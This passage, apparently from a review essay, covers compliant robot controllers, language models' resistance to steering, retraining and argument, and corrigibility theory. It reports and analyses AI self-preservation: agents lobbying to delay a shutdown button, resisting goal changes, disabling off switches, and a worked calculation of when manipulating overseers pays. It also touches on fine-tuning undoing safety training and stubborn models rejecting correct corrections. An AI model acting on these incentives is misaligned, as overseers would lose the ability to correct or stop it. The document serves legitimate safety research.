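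To measure this, Margolis and colleagues trained a network in the usual way while random forces acted on the robot, then pushed on the robot's hands as it stood still. Its stiffness was about 550 newtons per meter, so moving a hand by 10 centimeters took about 55 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5.6-kilogram object. Some of the displacement came from the robot shuffling its feet without changing its posture, so it was less compliant than this figure suggests. The network had no input that let a user request lower stiffness.

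Adding a reward for compliance works poorly because a robot that yields to a force departs from the recorded motion and loses the reward for tracking it. Margolis and colleagues instead used a separate program to calculate in advance the pose the whole body should take when a force acts on one hand. For a force F and a requested stiffness K, the hand should move by F/K, while the feet stay in place and the rest of the body keeps its balance and style. A force of 20 newtons should move the hand 50 centimeters at a stiffness of 40 newtons per meter, and 2 centimeters at 1,000 newtons per meter.

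During training, the network receives the original recording and the requested stiffness, but is rewarded for matching the compliant version. It has no direct measurement of the force, so it must infer it from the robot's joints and movements. After training, a single network's stiffness follows the user's setting from 40 to 1,000 newtons per meter. At the soft end of that range, the precomputed examples halved the error in how far the hand moved, compared with a network trained with only the compliance reward.

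In simulated tests, the robot had three unplanned collisions, when it raised its arm beside a wall, clipped a table with its hand while walking, and reached for a box that was not where it had been in the recording. At low stiffness, it hit these objects with far less force than the conventionally trained robot, nearly half as much according to the paper's overall summary. It could also pick up boxes of several widths using a single recording of someone lifting a 20-centimeter box, while the conventional robot squeezed the wider boxes with large spikes of force.

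When nothing was pushing on the robots, the soft one was less accurate at picking up a box. The average error in the position of key points on its body was 2.65 centimeters, against 1.36 for the conventional robot. In walking, the two were nearly equal, at 3.44 and 3.50 centimeters. The soft robot also took somewhat longer to train.

The stiffness setting lets the overseer control how far a push moves the robot. But it doesn't change the target, so the robot returns to the recorded movement when the push ends.

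### Did compliance make the robots less robust?

By definition, disturbances move a softer loop further. *CompliantBot* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the separate question of whether a soft robot is also more likely to fall over or fail at its task.

The method teaches a robot to give way when pulled, without needing examples of compliant movement. During training, a simulated spring sometimes pulls on part of the robot's body, and moving toward the spring's anchor reduces the force. While the spring pulls, the robot earns rewards for keeping that force low, and the rewards for its task count for less. In the softest setting, the task rewards don't count at all, although rewards for smooth and stable movement remain. When the pull ends, the task rewards return to their full weight, so the robot also learns to resume what it was doing.

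Li and colleagues compared this robot with two conventionally trained ones. One had never experienced the spring in training, and the other had experienced the same pulls but earned rewards only for its task. They also tested SoftMimic and another compliant controller, GentleHumanoid. Each controller imitated movements in 224 scenarios while a pull of 5 or 10 newtons acted for three seconds on one of seven parts of the body. The table gives averages for constant pulls and, in the last column, for a weak spring:

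| Controller | Trials completed | Displacement under a constant pull (cm) | Force from a weak spring (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no pulls in training | 97.5% | 10.0 | 7.04 |
| Conventional, pulls in training | 97.3% | 6.8 | 7.06 |
| CompliantBot | 99.8% | 18.8 | 6.56 |
| SoftMimic | 90.9% | 21.7 | 6.95 |
| GentleHumanoid | 95.3% | 13.4 | 6.89 |

Training with pulls alone made the conventional robot less responsive to a constant pull, reducing its displacement from 10.0 to 6.8 centimeters. When the robots walked at a commanded speed, a constant 10-newton pull on the right wrist moved it 27 centimeters without such training and 20 with it. With a spring instead of a constant pull, however, the robot trained with pulls moved slightly further than the one trained without them. This is some of the clearest evidence for the weak form of the claim, because the engineers were training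 for robustness and the robot also became harder for a person to guide by hand.

CompliantBot gave way nearly twice as far as the robot without such training and completed slightly more trials. After the pull ended, it returned to its task with less than a millimeter of additional error. It and both conventional robots completed every walking trial. CompliantBot was therefore less able to hold its position but showed no loss in its ability to stay upright and finish the task.

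However, the difference in completed trials is small, and each conventional result comes from only two training runs. The conventional robots also completed the same percentage of trials under every kind of pull, so their few failures may have had little to do with the pulling. The reduction in force was also modest, at about 7% for the weak spring in the imitation tests and 24% in the walking tests.

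The results under stronger pulls are better evidence that compliance can improve robustness. Li and colleagues applied forces of 50 and 70 newtons for two seconds, and CompliantBot completed the largest share of trials at both levels, although its training had included no force above 50 newtons. In a separate example, a spring pulled on the wrist of a dancing robot. The conventional robot resisted the rising force until it lost its balance and fell, while CompliantBot moved with the pull and stayed upright.

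Other compliant designs did worse. SoftMimic failed more often than the conventional robots, perhaps because its training applied forces only to the hands, while these tests also pulled on the torso and legs. Li and colleagues also tested a controller that plans its movements a short way ahead without a learned network, then added a rule that shifts its target in the direction of a measured force. Under a pull of 10 newtons while walking, the rule increased the wrist's displacement from about 2 centimeters to 19 but cut the share of completed trials from 75% to 50%. Whether compliance reduces robustness therefore seems to depend on whether the controller has learned to give way while keeping its balance.

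On a real robot, a person could lead CompliantBot sideways by the wrist as it walked, or make it step backward by pulling on its torso. A setting for the desired force determined how hard someone had to pull to stop it from walking forward. But the walking command never changed, so the training favors following it again as soon as the person lets go. Someone who pulled the robot back from a staircase would need to keep hold of it or change the command.

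CompliantBot also has no camera input and no information about why something is pulling on it. A sleeve caught on a door handle would move it the same way a person's hand would, though only while the sleeve stayed caught.

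## Do language models cancel wanted influences along with unwanted ones?

People can correct a language model with words, by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, or by training it further. Each of these methods can also be an unwanted influence, so each can be used to test whether a model that cancels unwanted influences also cancels wanted ones.

The clearest evidence that language models cancel wanted influences along with unwanted ones comes from how they respond to argument. A model trained only to resist incorrect challenges can almost stop responding to correct ones, although training on both kinds avoids this. Models recover from changes to their internal numbers too rarely for this to count as strong disturbance rejection. They also lose the effects of retraining easily, but feedback control doesn't cause that loss.

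### Altered activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to one layer's activations to push the output toward some concept. Researchers have used it to make models more honest or less prone to flattery, and an attacker with access to a model's internals could use it to do the opposite.

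In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover from such a push. They asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and boosted an unrelated concept throughout each answer. They adjusted the boost for each concept until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100, compared with about 90 without the boost. Another model scored the attempts and counted how often an answer broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again.

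Here the vector is the disturbance, the user's question sets the target, and the controlled variable is how well the text answers the question. This is a real feedback loop because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time and processes everything it has written so far before choosing the next.

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, restarted in 7.4% of its answers. About half of those restarts led to a better attempt, or 3.8% of all its answers. The four smaller models restarted and improved in less than 1% of theirs. In one case, steering toward body positions made Llama-3.3-70B begin an explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then said it had made a mistake and tried again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the new attempt still contained a stray reference to a law of optics. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892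 answers.

A strong feedback loop would remove most of any disturbance, but this one left more than 96% of steered answers without an explicit recovery. That count misses answers that returned to the subject without announcing it. The recovery rate also depended on the strength of the steering, whereas a linear loop removes the same fraction of a disturbance whatever its size. Weak steering had little effect, strong steering produced text too garbled to rescue, and restarts were most common at intermediate strengths.

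When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and explicit recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. They suggest that prompts could also suppress this behavior where steering is wanted. If so, an overseer could adjust this kind of disturbance rejection with plain-language instructions.

McKenzie and colleagues then searched for the parts of the model responsible and found 26 internal features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with its own question or the wrong one. Setting these features to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and explicit recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but three-quarters of the restarts happened without them, and the researchers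 do not claim to have isolated a monitoring circuit.

A further control limits what the recoveries imply about self-monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic opening of a steered answer into an unsteered run of the same model and let it continue. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the interference inside itself.

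The second control tested why the text stays on topic after a restart while the steering continues. Steered text scored 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 when it followed a passage of on-topic text from an unsteered run, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

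Detecting the interference would not be enough to resist it anyway. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when somebody had injected a vector and which concept it represented. The best detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Yet five of these models, when steered toward wrong answers to factual questions, gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. This was partly because the original models tended to produce gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent. The researchers also argue that the detection signal does not feed back into the computation that chooses the next word.

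If larger models were generally harder to steer, that would matter for oversight, but the evidence is weak. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) reports that steering becomes less effective as models grow, perhaps because the additional computation in larger models outweighs the steering vector. However, it fits a curve with three adjustable constants to only three models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) traced an apparent trend in the opposite direction to the measurements. The same nominal strength displaced between 12% and 27% of the activations in different sizes of one model family, with no clear relation to size. McKenzie and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the effect of steering on first attempts, but five models were too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and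 training.

They also warn that recovery could interfere with steering that overseers use for safety, because the model has "no way to distinguish" beneficial from adversarial steering. Their experiments did not test this, since they used only irrelevant concepts. If off-topic text is what triggers restarts, a vector that made answers more honest without changing the subject might not trigger any.

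### Retraining

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on far fewer examples to make it helpful and safe. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic when fine-tuned. They use "resistance" to mean that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior. They also describe a "rebound" when later training pushes the other way, with the model returning faster the further fine-tuning had moved it.

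Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a program that compresses all its training data with limited capacity. When a small new dataset arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. With a thousand times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen on the order of a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

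To test resistance, the researchers saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers produced a lower loss, meaning less prediction error, in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss might also have been lower because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

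To test for rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started out better but declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was steeper in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

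Elasticity describes how easily later training can undo a correction. It is not disturbance rejection with fine-tuning as the disturbance and the pretrained behavior as the target, because nothing in the model measures its distance from that target or acts to reduce it. A fine-tuned model that nobody trains again keeps its new behavior indefinitely, as Flint's satellite keeps a new orbit.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirm that rebound happens but explain it differently. Let a be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. Let q⁺ measure how narrowly its aligned answers concentrate on a few wordings, and let q⁻ do the same for its other answers. In the simplest case of their theory, each training step applies a rebound force of

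(1 − a)q⁻ − aq⁺

along with a separate force from the training data. If q⁺ and q⁻ are equal, the rebound force is negative when a is above one half and positive when it is below. It therefore pushes strongly aligned models and strongly misaligned ones back toward the middle. The pretraining data do not appear in the expression.

In their experiments, models that had learned to give misaligned answers stopped giving them after a few steps of training on harmless ones. Rebound can therefore help an overseer as well as hinder one. But this result doesn't decide between the two theories, because the models were mostly harmless before fine-tuning, so Ji and colleagues would also expect them to become harmless again.

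Huang and colleagues ran a three-stage experiment that separates the theories better. They trained a behavior into a model, trained it out until the model scored about as it had originally, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behavior came back in the third. The first stage must therefore have left a trace that the score did not reveal, and a simple pull toward the pretrained state does not explain that trace. A suppressed safety correction may then be quick to restore, but misalignment that seems to have been removed may also return quickly.

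They also found that corrections lasted longer when the training data was varied. Models taught safe answers from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models taught from varied examples, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. All these results come from supervised fine-tuning of models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale.

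*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also partly supports elasticity. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on ordinary, harmless instructions, choosing 3,000 examples at a time by gradient size, which is roughly how strongly each example would change the model. The examples with the largest gradients raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.1% to 18.4%, while those with middling gradients raised it to only 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also left the model closer to its pretrained version. But most of these examples required terse answers from a model trained to give long ones, and the evidence that their gradients point back toward the pretrained weights consists of modest correlations, which Bach and colleagues call preliminary. Whatever the mechanism, training a model for a harmless purpose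 can unintentionally undo an earlier safety correction.

### Argument

When a user disputes a model's answer, the challenge is a correction if the user is right and a disturbance if the user is wrong. The controlled variable is the answer, and the target is the truth. Both kinds of challenge enter as words in the conversation, so a model cannot distinguish them by where they enter. The analogy with a feedback loop is incomplete because the model has no sensor for the truth, only its own estimate of which answer is likely to be correct.

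In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared three ways of training models to handle challenges. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. One version used only cases where a model should keep its answer, another used only cases where it should give way, and a balanced version used both equally.

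Two tests gave very different impressions of Llama-3.1-70B. The first measured how often the model adopted misinformation under persistent persuasion. The second challenged right answers with wrong ones in half its cases and wrong answers with right ones in the other half.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Rejected a wrong challenge | Accepted a right challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
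| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resist-only training did best against misinformation, but it cut the model's acceptance of right challenges from 61.5% to 13.7%. It also didn't help the model reject wrong challenges in the second test, perhaps because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all. The tradeoff is clearer in the smaller Mistral-7B, where the same training raised rejection of wrong challenges from 25.3% to 64.7% and cut acceptance of right ones from 65.6% to 22.4%. The weak form of the claim predicts this tradeoff when disturbances and corrections enter at the same point and the designer trains only for rejection.

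Balanced training improved both scores in the 70B model, so the tradeoff is avoidable. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined how a smaller balanced model, Llama-3.1-8B, decides whether to switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed alternative were enough to predict correctly, in about 96% of cases, whether it would switch. It switched when it found the alternative more plausible, so it distinguished between challenges by their content.

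This works for trivia because plausible answers there tend to be correct. It would presumably work less well for a correction the model cannot check, such as an overseer's decision to change a project's purpose. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that training models to resist persuasion could make them "stubborn" and harder to control.

#### Newer models

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same link between resisting and accepting in recent commercial models. They measured how often a model adopted answers suggested by its user and by a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the reliable sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was much harder to mislead, but it also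 adopted far fewer well-supported suggestions.

Prompts that warned a model against deferring to its user reduced both its deference to the user and its responsiveness to reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues then set to zero the 1,000 weights that most supported deference to users. This reduced both deference to users and acceptance of correct answers from reliable sources, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed about the same. The models did respond to evidence, since they followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher.

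*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) argues that such results partly reflect tight limits on how much a model can write before answering. Lee asked models multiple-choice questions and then objected to each answer without giving a reason. When the model Qwen3-4B had to reply within 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones.

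Whether challenges help overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Qwen3-4B with long replies answered 66% of questions correctly before it was challenged. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). At these rates, challenges raise accuracy whenever initial accuracy is below 76%, which is 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136). On easier questions, where the model starts above 76%, challenges would make it less accurate.

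Lee also used activation steering to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers. When the model had to answer immediately, this reduced abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. The two behaviors therefore changed together when the model could not reason first. They seemed to separate in long replies, where internal signals that predicted which wrong answers a model would correct no longer helped predict which right ones it would abandon. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to Opus 5, but it suggests that a model that can reason before answering a challenge need not respond to all challenges in the same way.

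Some of the newest models reject wrong challenges very well. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gives models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's claim that it is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash in only 46.5%. On their own, these scores don't show whether the models accept corrections.

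*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures sycophancy, which is yielding to unsupported pressure, separately from stubbornness, which is keeping an answer despite contrary evidence. But its stubbornness test uses deliberately false evidence, so a model can count as stubborn for giving a true answer. The right label depends on whether the source of the pressure or evidence was entitled to change the answer.

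### Corrections in the middle of a task

A message that changes an agent's task changes its reference, just as turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature. In recent experiments, researchers mostly correct agents by message, so the results don't cover cases where a colleague changes the code without leaving a note.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 tasks on websites such as online shops and maps. Agents began with an incomplete, mistaken or overly detailed request and received a message with the necessary change about 60% of the way through. When the original request was mistaken, agents that never received the message almost always failed. With the message, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in more than half of the tasks, usually within about 15 further actions.

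The researchers also split the necessary information across several messages. The table gives the share of tasks completed after each number of messages:

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

Success mostly rose as the agents learned more of what the user wanted, so the corrections clearly had an effect. The low totals are harder to interpret because the comparison runs never received the missing information, so we can't separate difficulty with corrections from the ordinary difficulty of the tasks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

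Zou and colleagues describe an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave it a different starting point. In the failed attempt, the agent could acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the web form, so it reported times for the wrong route. The failures they describe do not look like opposition to the user. Here, changing the goal did not undo what the agent had already done toward the old one, just as it did not reset the stabilizer on China Airlines Flight 140.

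Studies often find that models don't fully incorporate external feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports this result and rules out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Feedback still helps a good deal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback on naturalistic examples raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

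Programming agents show the same pattern. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a system that watches an agent and sends it advice. In nearly all failed interventions, the advice was correct but the agent did not fully follow it. *TellOnce* (2026) found that agents may repeat behavior that a user has already corrected, and reduced this repetition with a system that stores corrections and applies them to later tasks.

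Users can also correct an agent more crudely, by interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, includes a user who asked for a change to a documentation file and saw the agent start running installation commands instead. The user interrupted the agent and repeated the request word for word.

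## Does the argument hold for systems that plan ahead?

People can correct a thermostat by turning its dial because the thermostat cannot move the dial itself. A system that plans ahead might be able to control what its goal is set to, and if it judges the future by its present goal, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal.

Planning can therefore make the strong form of the claim hold, but only for agents with certain objectives, and good disturbance rejection does not give an agent such an objective. An agent that is unsure of its goal and trusts its overseer has a reason to accept correction. Researchers have also designed objectives intended to remove an agent's reason to resist correction. Most of these designs are supported by proofs that depend on conditions a real system might not meet.

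### How a working dial can fail

Suppose a heating system predicts that the homeowner will turn the dial from 20 degrees to 15 tomorrow morning. If the system measures future errors against today's setting, it counts every hour at 15 degrees as a 5-degree error, which it could avoid by jamming the dial tonight. A designer could instead have it measure each hour's error against the dial's setting at that time. The morning change would then not count as an error, but the system could minimize its errors by keeping the dial at the temperature of the unheated house. An ordinary thermostat neither jams nor moves the dial, because it does not compare possible futures.

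Holtman (2020) simulated a planner with this kind of problem in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The public will eventually decide against petrol cars and press a button that changes the agent's rewards. A petrol car earns 2 points before the press and loses 2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

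The agent always switched to electric cars as soon as the public pressed the button. Without lobbying, the public pressed it after six steps. But the agent gave up only one petrol car, worth 2 points, for each step of lobbying, and it gained an extra 10 points for each step of delay. When one step of lobbying could delay the press by half a step, the agent lobbied from the beginning. When it could delay the press by one and a half steps or more, the public never pressed the button during the factory's lifetime.

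An overseer who tested this agent by pressing the button would find nothing wrong, because the trouble lies in what the agent does beforehand.

### The case for goal preservation

Soares and colleagues argue that such behavior is the default for agents that maximize expected utility, meaning the average score of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent usually achieves more of its current goal if it keeps pursuing that goal, so it has an incentive to keep the goal from changing. This remains true even if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because the change still counts as a loss under its current utility function.

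Several of the paper's authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, compares changing an AI's goal to offering someone a pill that would make them enjoy murder. The person would be content after taking the pill, but refuses it because they judge it by their current values.

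In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that an agent will use the same kind of thinking to get around a programmer's safeguards. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" for a capable agent. Their argument is closer to the strong form of the claim than anything in the control literature, because it treats correction as an obstacle like any other.

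Control theory does not supply the argument's premises. In the loop equations, the reference is set from outside, and no term evaluates futures in which it has changed. The argument requires an agent that judges the future by its current goal, knows that the overseer can change that goal, expects the change to make things worse by its current goal, and has a practical way to prevent it. A thermostat rejects disturbances well without meeting any of these conditions, and an agent could meet all of them and still be bad at holding anything steady. The theorems about world models are relevant only to what the agent knows about the overseer, and only in some environments.

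The claim about obstacles also depends on the objective. A planner that searches for clever routes will evade the overseer only if doing so scores better. The practical question is whether anyone can write an objective under which evasion does not score better.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the simplest version of the puzzle MIRI's researchers worked on. An AI pursues one utility function, U1, until somebody presses a button, and then pursues another, U2. If the AI can edit its own code while it pursues U1, it will delete the part that makes the switch. A programmer might therefore define a single function, V, that equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has. The AI would then keep the switching code and build the button into its successors. But it would also gain by getting someone to press the button if U2 is easier to satisfy, or by preventing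 that if U1 is easier.

Rescaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from each works only for a moment. After a setback, the AI expects a lower score from U1, so it gains by getting the button pressed. MIRI held workshops on the problem, and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares take these failures as a sign that correctability fits badly with the structure of planning, though they grant that the field has put far less effort into the question than physicists have into string theory. The failures are reasonable evidence that the problem is hard, but they do not show that a solution is impossible.

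### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reply in *The Off-Switch Game* that the trouble comes from giving an agent a goal it treats as certain. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or press the off switch.

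Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a person who always decides correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 6. If the person errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot then prefers to leave its off switch working because the switch helps it achieve its goal.

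If the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, the same calculation gives 20p − 10 for acting and 10p − 10e for deferring. Deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. So when the stakes are equal, the robot should defer if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
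|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | Never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain whether the action is good or bad gains nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational person and loses by deferring to anyone else. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to less restricted kinds of human error and also finds that whether to defer depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the person.

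Unlike the linear loop, this model can distinguish corrections from disturbances. Both enter at the same point and differ only in the information they give the robot. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike. Both stop the robot without providing any information about the action. A press by someone who knows what they want is evidence that the action is bad, so a robot whose goal is to help has a reason to let it take effect.

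A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident robot will treat a competent adult the same way. A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot be useful to them.

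#### When uncertainty is not enough

The robot's uncertainty also has to cover any mistake its programmers made in choosing its goal. Soares and colleagues raised this objection before the off-switch game appeared. They imagine an AI whose programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and may be trying to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them, because it doesn't doubt that satisfaction is the right goal. Carey and Everitt similarly note that an agent with inaccurate starting beliefs about human values may ignore instructions that would correct those beliefs.

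In the basic game, the person is also the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. A capable agent that reads widely and watches people closely would have many such sources. As it grew more confident, it would move down the table and could tolerate a lower rate of human error.

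Even a robot that shares the person's goals completely may resist being switched off if it has private information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each player sees only part of the situation. If the robot has seen a test result that the person has not, it may expect the person to stop a good action, which gives it a reason to disable the switch. Nayebi's later work on the same game explains that giving the person better information can make the robot *less* willing to wait, because the person learns something from the robot's choice to wait.

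### Agents that treat their goal as settled

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines the agents that the off-switch argument leaves out. Clark calls an agent's goal "settled" if the agent sees no corrective value in being overruled. This is a stronger condition than certainty about the goal, because an agent that is certain of its goal may still welcome an overseer who catches its mistakes in pursuing it.

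If the overseer intervenes with probability v, and an intervention reduces a settled agent's success by L on average, then oversight reduces the agent's expected success by v × L. Other things being equal, the agent does better as v falls, whatever its goal is. This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of a settled agent, as Clark concedes, so the argument's force depends on how many real systems have settled goals, which is disputed.

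An incentive to weaken oversight does not mean that acting on it pays. Clark compares each possible response with simply accepting the risk. If a response succeeds with probability q, recovers an amount Δ, costs c to attempt, and with probability p provokes an intervention that costs d′, the agent's net gain is

qΔ − c − p(d′ − vL)

Suppose that full success is worth 100 points, v is 0.1 and L is 50, so oversight lowers the agent's expected score by 5 points. A campaign to make the overseers less vigilant has an even chance of recovering 4 of those 5 points, and uses up half a point. If it also has a 10% chance of provoking an intervention that takes away 50 points, its net effect is 2 − 0.5 − 4.5, a loss of 3 points, and the agent does better to comply. If that chance is only 1%, the agent gains about 1 point. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why detection matters even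 when nobody can change the agent's goal.

Clark also argues that a benevolent goal does not protect oversight. An agent that wants people to flourish cannot achieve this by killing them, but it could still manipulate the few who could stop it. Clark puts the staff of the leading AI laboratories and their regulators at around 20,000 people, or about one in 400,000 of the world's population. Manipulating all of them would barely reduce total human welfare, so even a modest gain from escaping their control could outweigh the harm. This assumes that the manipulation harms only the overseers. The calculation fails if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the agent to account.

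The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Clark discusses, doubts the broader claim that nearly any goal leads to self-preservation. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean toward preserving those desires and keeping its options open, but not toward ensuring its own survival. Clark answers that the veto argument does not depend on random goals. If achieving a goal takes time and requires the agent to keep working, a shutdown makes success less likely. That answer is sound, but it does not show how strong the incentive would be in any system that developers train.

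### Removing the reason to resist

The oldest proposal for changing the objective is to make the agent indifferent to being stopped. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. A clever AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

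Soares and colleagues turn this idea into a utility function. The agent receives its normal utility, U_N, if nobody presses the shutdown button. If somebody does, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, U_S, plus a compensation equal to

(expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

If the agent expects 100 from its work and 20 from shutting down, the compensation is 80, and it expects 100 either way. If its prospects at work later fall to 60, the compensation falls to 40. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not accept any loss of normal utility just to make a press more or less likely. Holtman's simulated factory shows the same balance. The agent stopped lobbying when an electric car earned exactly 2 points after the press. It lobbied to delay the press when the reward was lower and to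 hasten it when the reward was higher.

A serious side effect of indifference, though, is that the agent also won't give up any normal utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey the shutdown command would lower its normal utility by 1 point. Leaving the command out might lower U_S by 1,000, but the compensation would rise by the same amount, so the agent leaves it out.

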